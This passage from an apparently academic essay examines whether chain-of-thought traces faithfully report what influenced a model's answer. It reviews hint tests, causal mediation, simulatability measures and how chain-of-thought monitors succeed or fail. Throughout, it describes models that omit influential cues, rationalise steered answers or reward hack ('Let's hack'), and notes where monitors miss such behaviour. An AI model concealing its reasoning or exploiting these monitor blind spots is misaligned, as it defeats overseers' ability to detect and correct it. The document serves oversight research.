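| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 with the first classifier and seventh with the second. In a companion study, Young found that agreement between classifiers on the professor hints was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

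A phrase search cannot show whether a trace presents the hint as a cause. Suppose that trace C began, "The note gives 32, but I will work it out for myself." The search would count this as an acknowledgement, although the trace would now deny relying on the note, the one thing that made the difference to the answer. The sentence would still be useful to an overseer, because she would learn from it that there was a note to remove.

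Some traces are hard to classify. One question given to DeepSeek-R1 described an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. Her doctors could seek a legal guardian (option B) or respect her refusal (option C). The prompt included code suggesting that the grader would accept only B. The model's reasoning supported C at length, mentioned several times that the code accepted B, and ended with C. The model then answered B, with a justification that never mentioned the code. Claude Opus 4.8 classified this as acknowledging the hint, but the older Claude 3 Opus did not. Across the DeepSeek-R1 transcripts from the same tests, the older judge found a rate of acknowledgment close to Chen and colleagues' 39%, and the newer one found a much higher rate. The choice of judge may therefore explain much of the difference between the published figures, but without human labels there is no way to tell which judge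 is right.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their judge, the small model gpt-oss-20b, with human readers. It agreed with them on 80 of 100 traces, but would have agreed on about 84 if it had never reported an acknowledgement. This is because the error rates they report imply that the humans found an acknowledgement in only about 16 traces. The judge found 5 of these and wrongly reported acknowledgements in 9 others.

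### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace can fail a hint test because it is incomplete, not because it is unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so a trace, which is a single sequence of text, has to leave some out. Their title is a reply to Barez and colleagues, whose completeness requirement covers only the critical causes. A hint that changed the answer seems to be a critical cause, so the two sides disagree about more than whether a trace can include everything.

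To test their view, they gave multiple-choice questions to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and repeated part of the work on two larger ones, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B. They used three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares marking an option. By the usual standard, the models did very poorly. With the metadata hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it switched to the hinted answer on 2,282 of 2,376 easy science questions and acknowledged the hint on 10 of them.

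They then applied two other measures to the traces that had failed. Filler Tokens replaces the trace with meaningless filler, and FUR trains the model to forget a step of its reasoning. Under both measures, the trace counts as faithful if the answer changes.

Many of the traces passed, but the pass rate varied widely. With the black squares, 47 of Qwen-3-32B's 65 failed traces on one set of questions passed the filler test. With the metadata hint, only 1 of Llama-3.3-70B's 471 did. With the professor hint, 32 of 34 traces by Llama-3.2-3B passed the forgetting test. Zaman and Srivastava had to exclude another 20 because the test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace.

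The forgetting test's results also depend on how strongly researchers apply it. In trials with gemma-3-4b-it on the science questions, doubling the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, raised the share of traces judged faithful from 26.7% to 80%. Zaman and Srivastava sensibly chose rates that left at least 95% of the model's other answers unchanged, but a different threshold would have produced different results.

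Even if both measures were perfectly reliable, passing them would not show that an omission was harmless. The filler test measures whether the answer depended on the text, so the misleading trace C would pass if the model had needed the false 15 to get to 32. The forgetting test comes closer to checking the trace's content, because it tests whether the model relies on the content of a step, but it does not test for causes that the trace omits.

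Zaman and Srivastava give examples of both kinds of fault. One question asks what sort of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and correctly answers "closed". With the metadata hint, it writes that electricity needs an unobstructed path, so the path must be "open". This trace has the same fault as trace C, since it offers a bad reason in place of the hint, and "incomplete" understates that fault. Another question asks what kind of environment left fossilised wood in a desert. Without a hint, the model answers "desert". With the professor hint, it reasons that the wood must have come from trees and correctly answers "forest". This reasoning is sound but omits the professor, so "incomplete" seems the right word for the trace.

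### Reading one trace or many

A model that omits a hint once may mention it if it answers again. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with a score called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled traces mentions the hint. If m of n sampled traces mention it, the score is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. Suppose that 4 traces out of 20 mention the hint. For k = 1 the score is 0.20, and for k = 5 it is 1 − 4,368/15,504, or about 0.72. Exactly the same 20 traces produce both scores, and 16 of them still omit the hint.

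For the professor hint, the scores of gemma-3-4b-it and Llama-3.3-70B rose above 0.8 at k = 32. For the other two hints, scores barely rose for most models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is due to tight limits on how many tokens a model can write.

This does not follow, because sampling more traces does not make any of them longer. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give the model more room in a single trace. The evidence on trace length does not support the explanation either. Chen and colleagues found that traces that omitted the hints were longer than the others. Young found no consistent relationship between length and acknowledgement across his models. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the second-shortest traces and had the second-highest rate of acknowledgement, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest traces and ranked tenth for acknowledgement.

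Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that their score only picks out the occasional faithful trace. They reply that the score rises steadily with k, the number of traces sampled, and that random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every hint. But the chance of finding at least one mention can never fall as k increases, whatever the reason for the mentions. Random mentions can also produce very different curves for different hints. If each trace independently has a 5% chance of mentioning the professor and a 0.1% chance of mentioning the black squares, the scores at k = 32 are about 0.81 and 0.03.

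The judge's errors make the scores harder to interpret. It wrongly reported an acknowledgement in about 11% of the traces in which humans found none. If these errors were independent, the judge would report at least one false acknowledgement among 5 such traces more than 40% of the time, and among 32 almost always. The scores for the black squares are too low for the judge to be this unreliable on every hint. But a trace can easily mention the professor without acknowledging his influence, so errors might explain part of the rise for that hint.

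An overseer usually has only one trace, so the score at k = 1 applies to her. She could use the other scores if she were able to run the model again. The chance that at least one of five traces mentions the note is 0.72, so sampling four more would be a good way to discover a possible cause. To decide whether to believe the traces that mention the note or those that don't, she would then need to remove the note and see what happened.

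### Influence that passes through the trace

A hint may leave signs inside the network even when the trace does not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava looked for such signs with the logit lens, a method that converts the network's intermediate states into predictions of the next word. In traces that never mentioned the hint, related words such as "professor" or "Stanford" were sometimes among the top predictions. They tended to appear near the word "answer", after words like "however" and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint was active where the reasoning changed direction, but not that it affected the answer.

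To study its effect, they used causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's influence into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that does not. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it. Let c and c_h be the traces that the model writes in response to each. Since the trace is text, researchers can pair either trace with either question and measure p_h, the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are averages over the questions, which E denotes:

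NDE = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

NIE = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

The first adds the hint but keeps the trace that the model wrote without it. The second leaves the hint out but inserts the trace that the model wrote under its influence. Here are some invented probabilities of the answer 32 for a single question:

| | Trace written without the note | Trace written with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Note absent from the prompt | 0.10 | 0.55 |
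| Note present in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. In an ordinary run, the note changes both the prompt and the trace, so its total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.75 because the note and the trace reinforce each other. With the second trace in place, adding the note raises the probability by 0.35 instead of 0.30. So there is no single correct figure for how much of the influence went through the trace, though here it was clearly more than half.

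Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three smaller models on every set of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, while the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. The traces also influenced the answer by making the other options less likely. Part of the hint's influence therefore reached the answer through traces that did not mention it.

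The researchers present this as evidence that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. But a trace can transmit an influence without reporting it, as traces B and C show. Suppose we remove the totals from both, so that the model cannot repeat them, and insert the traces into a prompt without the note. Trace B lists the sides as 5, 12 and 13, so the model will almost certainly answer 30, and the indirect effect is zero or slightly negative. Trace C lists them as 5, 12 and 15, so the model will probably answer 32, and the indirect effect is large. A reader who took a large indirect effect as a sign of faithfulness would therefore prefer trace C, with its invented hypotenuse, to trace B.

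Qwen-3-32B provides an example of the negative case. When traces it wrote with the metadata hint in the prompt were inserted into a prompt without the hint, they made the hinted answer less likely on both sets of questions. The model had still given the hinted answer after writing those traces, so the hint must have influenced the answer by some means other than the trace.

Other researchers ran similar experiments on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They put longer and longer opening portions of a trace into a prompt without the hint. The proportion of hinted answers tended to increase gradually, as if the hint had slightly influenced many choices about what to write. Every sentence in such a trace could be true and relevant even if the hint determined which true sentences the model chose.

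### When an omission matters

A hint test compares the answer a model gives with the hint to the answer it gives without it. The test therefore asks a contrastive question, such as "why 32 rather than 30?", and the experimenter has set it up so that the hint explains the difference. A trace that omits the hint fails to answer that question, but an overseer may be asking a different one. If she wants to know whether the model can apply Pythagoras' theorem, trace B shows that it can, and the missing note doesn't matter. If she wants to know whether a model ever used a leaked answer key, she needs to know about the key even when the model would have given the same answer without it, and a hint test excludes those cases from the start.

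Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test prioritizes some of the factors behind a decision over others and therefore measures plausibility. They are right that the experimenter chooses which factor to look for, but the experiment also shows that this factor changed the answer. That result does not depend on whether a reader finds the trace convincing. A fairer objection is that the test measures only whether a trace reports one particular cause, but researchers describe the result as the faithfulness of the whole trace.

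The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist defends omission more generally in the 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. According to the essay, researchers had mostly tested whether the answer depended only on the trace, and a trace can fail that test and still be an accurate account of the model's reasoning. People also leave out most of what influenced them when they explain themselves, partly because they are unaware of it and partly because it would take too long to write down. We don't usually call such explanations unfaithful, and nostalgebraist sees no reason to expect more of a language model.

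This is a good defence of most omissions, but not all. A doctor explaining why she prescribed a drug need not mention her years at medical school. But if she prescribed it only because the manufacturer paid her, an explanation that omits the payment leaves out what her patient most needs to know. A hint that changes a model's answer is more like the payment than like medical school.

The essay also said that the model explanations in Turpin and colleagues' study stayed roughly constant while the answers changed. nostalgebraist later added a note saying that this was incorrect but that the error did not affect the general conclusions. Turpin and colleagues had reported that models steered towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that rationalised it. Such a model leaves out the bias and also gives the reader other reasons to believe the answer. The comparison with people does not excuse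 this, since we object when people do the same.

A hint test gives traces B and C the same mark because neither mentions the note. An overseer who checks the sum in trace B will see that something is missing and can start looking for it. If she checks trace C instead, she will find the false 15 and think she has found the cause. She might then work on the model's arithmetic and not remove the note.

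## Judging a chain of thought by what a reader can do with it

The overseer who tries to correct the model's arithmetic found trace C easy to read, and it added up correctly. Without looking inside the network, she could also ask whether a trace lets her predict what the model will do, or whether it lets her detect that the model has misbehaved. Both standards fit the epistemic conception of explanation because they judge a text by what a reader can do with it, but they are harder for a false trace to meet than clarity is.

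### Whether readers are convinced

To find out whether explanations help people spot a model's mistakes, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers:

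| Material shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw reasoning accepted far more of the right answers and about as many of the wrong ones. Their judgements were as accurate overall as those of people who saw arguments on both sides. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points between groups may be due to chance.

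The participants also rated whether the material helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments, at 83.0%, compared with 56.5% for the raw traces. Yet the one-sided arguments were the material least connected to how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterwards to argue for that answer.

When participants felt they had understood a raw trace, they trusted the answer more but did not judge it any better. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, the figures were 35.6% and 66.7%.

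This experiment tested whether readers could recognise a wrong answer, not an unfaithful trace. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Manasi Sharma and others that bears more directly on faithfulness. When participants in that study saw the responses separately, they found those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

Readers do respond to some faults. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared responses with and without explanations, and some of the explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but contradictions made them rely less on wrong ones. Trace B contains a contradiction and trace C does not, so we expect readers to trust trace C more.

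The layout of the reasoning also affects how well readers can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats and planted a single error in some of them. With a plain chain of thought, participants located the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound traces. With a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet the plan format was the favourite, with 13 votes to 11 for the plain one. The participants' preferences were a poor guide to which format helped them most, though a two-vote margin is too small to show that people prefer the worse format, and each percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements.

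Trace C would do well in a test like this because its one wrong step is easy to find. A reader who finds it learns that the reasoning is unsound, but not whether the model reasoned that way.

In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions on a narrow task with and without a model's explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher. The study is small, but it suggests that explanations can help readers answer correctly as well as persuade them.

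Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a trace influenced later parts. They deleted one sentence at a time from traces for simple arithmetic problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they counted the deleted one as a cause. Then 80 people answered 50 questions, picking the cause from four earlier sentences each time. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

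In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the task is to pick the earlier sentence that explains "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model would have begun a different sentence. A reader might instead pick the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but deleting that mention did not remove the information, because the problem itself also gives the distance.

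Participants in the test therefore had to judge why the model wrote one sentence at a given point rather than another. The question included the alternative sentence, so they knew which comparison to make, but they still did badly. An overseer more often wants to know which facts the answer depended on, and people may be better at judging that.

### Predicting the answer to the same prompt

Simulatability is how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's output. In the simplest version, the reader sees the prompt and the explanation and predicts the model's answer to that prompt.

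One difficulty is that the explanation may give the answer away. All three traces for the triangle problem end with "Total 32", so anyone can predict 32 from any of them. Deleting the totals fixes this. The reader then wrongly expects 30 from trace B, but still correctly expects 32 from trace C as well as trace A.

Testing whether a reader can predict the model's answer to the same prompt applies Hempel's standard of expectability. A trace passes if it gives the reader grounds to expect the answer, but as in the barometer example, those grounds need not include the cause. The test is weaker than Hempel's account, which also required true premises and would have rejected the false 15.

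Adding that requirement would not be enough. If the model copies its answer from a correct note but writes out a derivation using the Pythagorean theorem, every premise is true and the reader correctly predicts 30, even though the model did not use the derivation to get its answer.

### Predicting answers to changed prompts

In a harder test, the reader predicts what the model would answer if the prompt were different. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues called this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. If the model then says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

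Something similar happened with GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it answered yes, with the explanation that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect it to answer yes for pork belly too, but it answered no.

Chen and colleagues measured an explanation's precision and generality. Precision is the share of changed prompts for which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only the prompts for which the explanation implies a prediction. Generality is how varied those prompts are. If a reader considers five changed prompts, can infer an answer to four of them, and is right about three, the precision is 3/4.

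On yes-or-no questions, average precision was about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reasoning that GPT-4 wrote before answering had a precision of 81.1%, and explanations it wrote afterwards had 83.9%, so putting the reasoning first did not make it a better guide to the model's behaviour. To check the measure, the researchers also made models defend answers they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the measure can detect bad explanations.

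Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.388, so readers agreed to some extent about which explanations were convincing. But plausibility was almost unrelated to precision, with a correlation of 0.012, so the more convincing explanations were no better at helping readers predict the model.

Removing the note from the triangle problem is a test of this kind. Trace A passes it, and trace C fails because it still leads the reader to expect 32. Trace B gives no clear guidance because its steps lead to 30 but its total is 32.

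Precision therefore separates two failures that a hint test counts as the same. It falls for trace C, which implies something false, but is unaffected by trace B, which implies nothing definite. For the same reason, it penalizes vague explanations too little, because they give a reader few predictions to get wrong.

Readers can also predict a good deal without an explanation. If a model says that a patient has heart disease, it will probably say the same of a very similar patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

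Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a reader predicts 80% of the answers correctly without the explanations and 86% with them. The gain is 0.06/0.20, or 0.3, so the explanations removed 30% of her errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, with five language models as readers. The gain from the explanations ranged from 11% to 37%, and the researchers drew the same conclusions when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations that users see. The models' own explanations also helped readers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outsider can't supply, even though Palod's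 participants found the outsider's account more helpful.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used this kind of test to train models. In one version, they add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model reads both and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and training favours rewrites that lead to a correct prediction.

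The method also rewards a model for not claiming that a cue influenced its answer when it didn't. It does not discourage the model from following cues, so a trained model might defer to professors as much as before, but its chain of thought should disclose this. This seems the right aim, since a chain of thought can be faithful even when the reasons it gives are bad.

Training raised the score on tests with cues by about 35 points, but predictions improved by only about 2 points with more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. The gains also did not extend to cues that steer a model away from an answer instead of towards one. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have reported both kinds of cue, so these models had apparently learned something narrower.

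### Does passing these tests mean tracking causes?

An overseer could keep changing the prompt, and each new test would rule out some false accounts that survived the earlier ones. Suppose a trace reads, "Notes distract me, and when I am distracted I take the hypotenuse to be 15." From this she would correctly predict 32 with the note and 30 without it. If she changes the note to 40, she would still predict 32, but the model answers 40.

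If a reader can use an account to predict the answer correctly however she changes the note, with everything else kept fixed, the account is accurate about how the answer depends on the note. It therefore meets the condition of the weaker ontic thesis, at least for this cause. With enough tests of the right kind, a standard based on the reader's expectations gives the same result as one based on causes.

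But it does so only for the causes she varies. "I give whatever figure is in the note" and "I choose a hypotenuse that makes the total match the note" describe different processes, and in the second the false hypotenuse contributes to the answer. Yet they make the same predictions for every note, so she cannot tell them apart by changing the note. She would have to alter the model's written reasoning or intervene on the network.

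The choice of changed prompts matters even when the cause is in the prompt. Mayne and colleagues took theirs from real data, partly because artificial changes can produce incoherent cases, such as patients whose symptoms make no medical sense. But in real data, causes often vary together. Suppose older patients also tend to have higher cholesterol, and a model that relies on age gives cholesterol as its reason. A reader who believes it will predict the model's answers correctly whenever the two rise and fall together, even though cholesterol no more causes those answers than a falling barometer causes a storm.

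We need two patients who differ in age but not in cholesterol to expose the false reason. Mayne and colleagues pair questions that differ in no more than two features, so some of their pairs may meet this condition. Changing one feature at a time is still the best way to find out whether that feature matters, although Mayne and colleagues make a fair criticism of earlier tests that vary only one concept at a time, which is that a model's reasons can interact.

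A true explanation can also fail a test of whether it helps a reader predict the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. A reader can't tell from this whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill unless she also knows what weight it would give for the bill, so a wrong guess doesn't mean the explanation is at fault.

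### Detecting misbehaviour

An overseer may not need to predict every answer if she only wants to know whether the model is doing something it shouldn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. Someone can then block the output, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

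Li and colleagues define monitorability in terms of such a reader. A behaviour is monitorable for a given class of monitors if one of them can detect it from the trace or the response more accurately than some baseline on held-out test cases. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor and the behaviour as well as the trace. A stronger monitor may detect what a weaker one misses, and the same monitor may detect one behaviour well and another badly.

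Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure, because misbehaviour is usually rare. Suppose that a cue changes a model's answer in 160 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 84% of the time and useless. When Hase and Potts test whether a monitor can detect a cue's influence, they therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influenced runs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other runs that it flags. The silent monitor has a G-mean of 0. A monitor that flags 80 of the 160 influenced runs and 42 of the other 840 is right 87.8% of the time, only slightly more often than the silent monitor, but its G-mean is √(0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.69.

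The measure weights the two rates equally, which may not suit every overseer. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to have the model try again.

A monitor can succeed by using signs that don't explain the model's answer. Suppose a model's traces tend to be shorter when it has followed a note. A monitor that flags short traces will catch some of these cases, even though the shortness did not cause the answer and does not describe what did. The objection that a barometer predicts a storm without explaining it does not apply here, because an overseer who wants a warning needs only the prediction.

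But a sign is reliable only while whatever connects it to the behaviour stays in place. If developers later train the model to write briefly about everything, short traces will stop being a warning. A sign may also fail to show the overseer what to fix. Trace A is a better warning than a short trace because the overseer also learns about the note from it.

Models sometimes state their intentions openly. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their training have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Such a sentence may be both a sign of the misbehaviour and part of its explanation. Korbak and colleagues add that incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a monitor, and they regard tests of faithfulness as only a proxy for monitorability.

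Monitoring can also fail when the trace contains the information the monitor needs. Li and colleagues cite work by Anwar and others that distinguishes these failures from those in which the information is missing. Their jury of three language models seems to have had the information it needed when it accepted the false account of a memory overflow. Even with the reference answer, the jury struggled to classify each security analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

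For one model's analyses, the jury agreed with the human labels 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have reached by always choosing the most common label. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. A human expert who received the same material agreed moderately well with the original labels, so the material was sufficient for a competent reader.

Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the written reasoning corresponded to something inside the model. When they suppressed a pattern of activity associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of faithfulness, but the jury's poor performance is not evidence against faithfulness.

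In their other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers an authority's hint had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success does not show that the reasoning helped. To avoid crediting the trace with information that was in the answer, Hase and Potts also have a model predict from the answer alone.

### How long the signs will last

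Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal misbehaviour. First, some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results. While the model processes a single token, information passes only from earlier layers of the network to later ones, so a long enough sequence of steps has to pass through the text. Second, on easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

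A chain of thought is more reliable for a reader when the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, because the text is then a cause of the answer and the model cannot simply leave it out. Even then, the visible part may look harmless while other relevant reasoning stays inside the network. A mere tendency to write reasoning down is less reliable, since it could disappear with the next round of training.

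This makes OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra more worrying when taken together, because a model that can complete more tasks without a chain of thought has less need to write down its reasoning. But that does not show what caused its monitorability to fall, and the fall may be larger or smaller on other tests or with other monitors.

Training a model on a reader's verdict about its reasoning can make the reasoning look better while making it less informative. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by checking the reader's prediction against what the model does, so a trace gets no reward just for being convincing.

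### When the reader is another model

Most of the readers in these experiments on prediction and monitoring were language models. To check whether this matters, Chen and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 and people drew the same conclusion from an explanation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.486, about as well as people agreed with one another (0.504). The older GPT-3 scored 0.339. A capable model can therefore stand in for human readers on simple questions, but we can't assume the same for harder ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both kinds of reader and has them make predictions before and after seeing the explanation.

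It is unclear what it would mean for a monitor to understand a trace, but De Regt's notion of understanding as an ability is easier to apply than the notion of understanding as a feeling of clarity. We can test the ability as we would in a person, by removing the note and checking whether the monitor predicts the change in the answer. We can do this without settling whether the monitor also grasps anything, as a factive view requires. We have no good way to tell whether a monitor has a feeling of clarity, and Trout's argument suggests that knowing this wouldn't help much.

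A text can pass this test even if only a machine can use it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests examining whether AI monitors can understand reasoning that people cannot. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful explanation of it if the reader may be a machine, although people can do almost nothing with them. A monitor might likewise use the printout of every number the model computed, which was useless to a human overseer, to detect that the model had copied a note.

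The human overseer would still have to find out what the monitor had detected. If the monitor reports that the model copied a note, she cannot check this against the printout, but she can rerun the model without the note to see whether the answer changes. A report that the run merely looks suspicious warns her without giving her an explanation.

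## Which conception overseers need

A warning is enough for an overseer who only has to decide whether to stop a run. If she wants to repair the model, or to decide what it may do unsupervised next month, she needs to know why it behaved as it did. This suggests an argument that she should ask for true causes:

1. Overseers use chains of thought to decide what to permit or correct, including in situations they have not yet seen.
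2. Such decisions are reliable only if the beliefs that the text gives an overseer about the causes of the model's behaviour are true where they bear on the decision.
3. An overseer's sense of understanding does not ensure that these beliefs are true.
4. Therefore, the standard for judging a chain of thought must include an ontic condition, that the text is accurate about the causes that bear on the decision.

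An overseer's beliefs need not all be true for the argument to hold. Someone deciding whether to delete the note from the triangle prompt can believe that the model "looked up" the figure, as long as she is right about the note.

Barez and colleagues give an example of the kind of false belief that does matter. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and according to the chain of thought, there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the chain of thought will try to improve detection, when the fault is in classification.

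### Checking a proof

Some people read a chain of thought to check its argument rather than to learn about the model. Suppose a model writes a proof and a mathematician checks it line by line. If every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines, the theorem is true, even if the model copied the whole proof from its training data. On the ontic conception, the proof would explain the model's output only if it showed how the model arrived at it, but the mathematician doesn't need to know that. Hempel's inferential version of the epistemic conception suits her better, because she wants a valid argument from true premises.

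This exception covers only what the reader has checked. Suppose that after 50 good proofs the mathematician starts accepting the model's proofs unread. She now assumes that whatever in the model produced the good proofs will keep producing them. If the model copied all 50, she has little reason to expect a good proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. The claim that overseers use the text to decide what to permit in new situations therefore applies to her only once she stops checking each line.

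### Watching an agent for misconduct

Suppose an agent, a model that runs programs and uses other tools, works on a company's servers. A monitor reads its chain of thought and can suspend the agent. The monitor does its job if it suspends most of the bad runs and few of the good ones. It can do this by relying on a sign that correlates with misconduct, such as an unusually short chain of thought, without correctly identifying any causes.

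Versions of the epistemic conception that value prediction imply that the company should use any sign that helps it predict what the agent will do. An overseer who insisted on a full and accurate account of the agent's reasons would have to ignore an incomplete trace even if it contained an incriminating sentence, which would be foolish. Barez and colleagues accept this, writing that a monitor can benefit from an unfaithful trace as long as it contains some information about malicious intent.

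To keep these uses apart, Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model attach a "licensing statement", which lists the links between the model, its trace, its answer and the monitor's verdict. For each link that the claim requires, the statement records whether the evidence supports it, fails to support it, or leaves it as an assumption. The claim is licensed only if every required link is supported. If some are assumptions and the rest are supported, the licence is conditional.

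In their example, which uses their own results for DeepSeek-14B, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to misleading claims of authority. Their monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, so the university may use it to flag answers swayed by such claims in similar cases. The university may only conditionally treat the answers as products of the stated reasoning, because nobody has tested whether changing the reasoning changes the answers.

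It may not show students the traces as accounts of how the assistant reached its answers. The traces mentioned the authority in 73% of cases, but seven attempts to locate its influence at a compact site in the network failed, so the mentions might not have matched the computation. This standard is stricter than the ontic condition in the argument above. If an experiment shows that the claim of authority changed an answer, a trace that gives the claim as its reason is accurate about what the answer depended on, wherever in the network the influence passed. Li and colleagues are still right to be cautious, because a trace can mention an authority without giving it as a reason.

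*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also separates the two uses, scoring the same reasoning for simulatability and for monitorability.

The case of the agent shows that the second premise is too broad. A decision to suspend a run can be reliable even if the trace gives nobody a true belief about causes. But the next morning the company has to decide what to change. It might withdraw the agent's access to some files, rewrite its instructions or ask the developer to retrain it, and the right choice depends on why the agent misbehaved. For this decision, the same trace has to meet a higher standard than it did overnight.

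The company also needs some reason to expect the sign to work on new tasks or a new agent. It can get this by testing the monitor on new cases, so the trace doesn't have to provide it. The second premise holds only when the overseer's decision depends on what the text leads her to believe about causes.

### What the third premise leaves open

The claim that a sense of understanding does not ensure truth is the safest of the three. Trout argued for it on historical and psychological grounds. Participants in Palod's study said they understood best when reading arguments a different model had written afterwards.

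But this premise rules out little beyond the view that an explanation succeeds whenever its audience feels that they understand, which few philosophers hold. Strevens and Khalifa hold factive views of understanding, which already include the ontic condition, so they could accept the argument's conclusion. The argument therefore does not favour the ontic conception over theirs.

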